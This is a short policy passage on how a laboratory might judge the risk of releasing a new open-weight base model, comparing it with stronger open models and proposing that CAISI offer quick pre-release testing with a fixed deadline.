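A new base model is harder to judge, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. The laboratory could instead compare it with larger open models on relevant tests. If it is clearly weaker than several of them, attackers would gain little from it, and an expensive worst-case study would be hard to justify. If it comes close to the best open model in biology or cybersecurity, the laboratory needs help from people with better tests.

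Governments could provide that help cheaply. CAISI already downloads open weights and runs them on its own servers, and it has private tests that a small laboratory couldn't write and shouldn't have to. A laboratory could submit its weights a few weeks before publication and get back a short report. The service would need a deadline, because open-ended delays would effectively ban small developers from releasing models, since they can't wait as long as OpenAI can.
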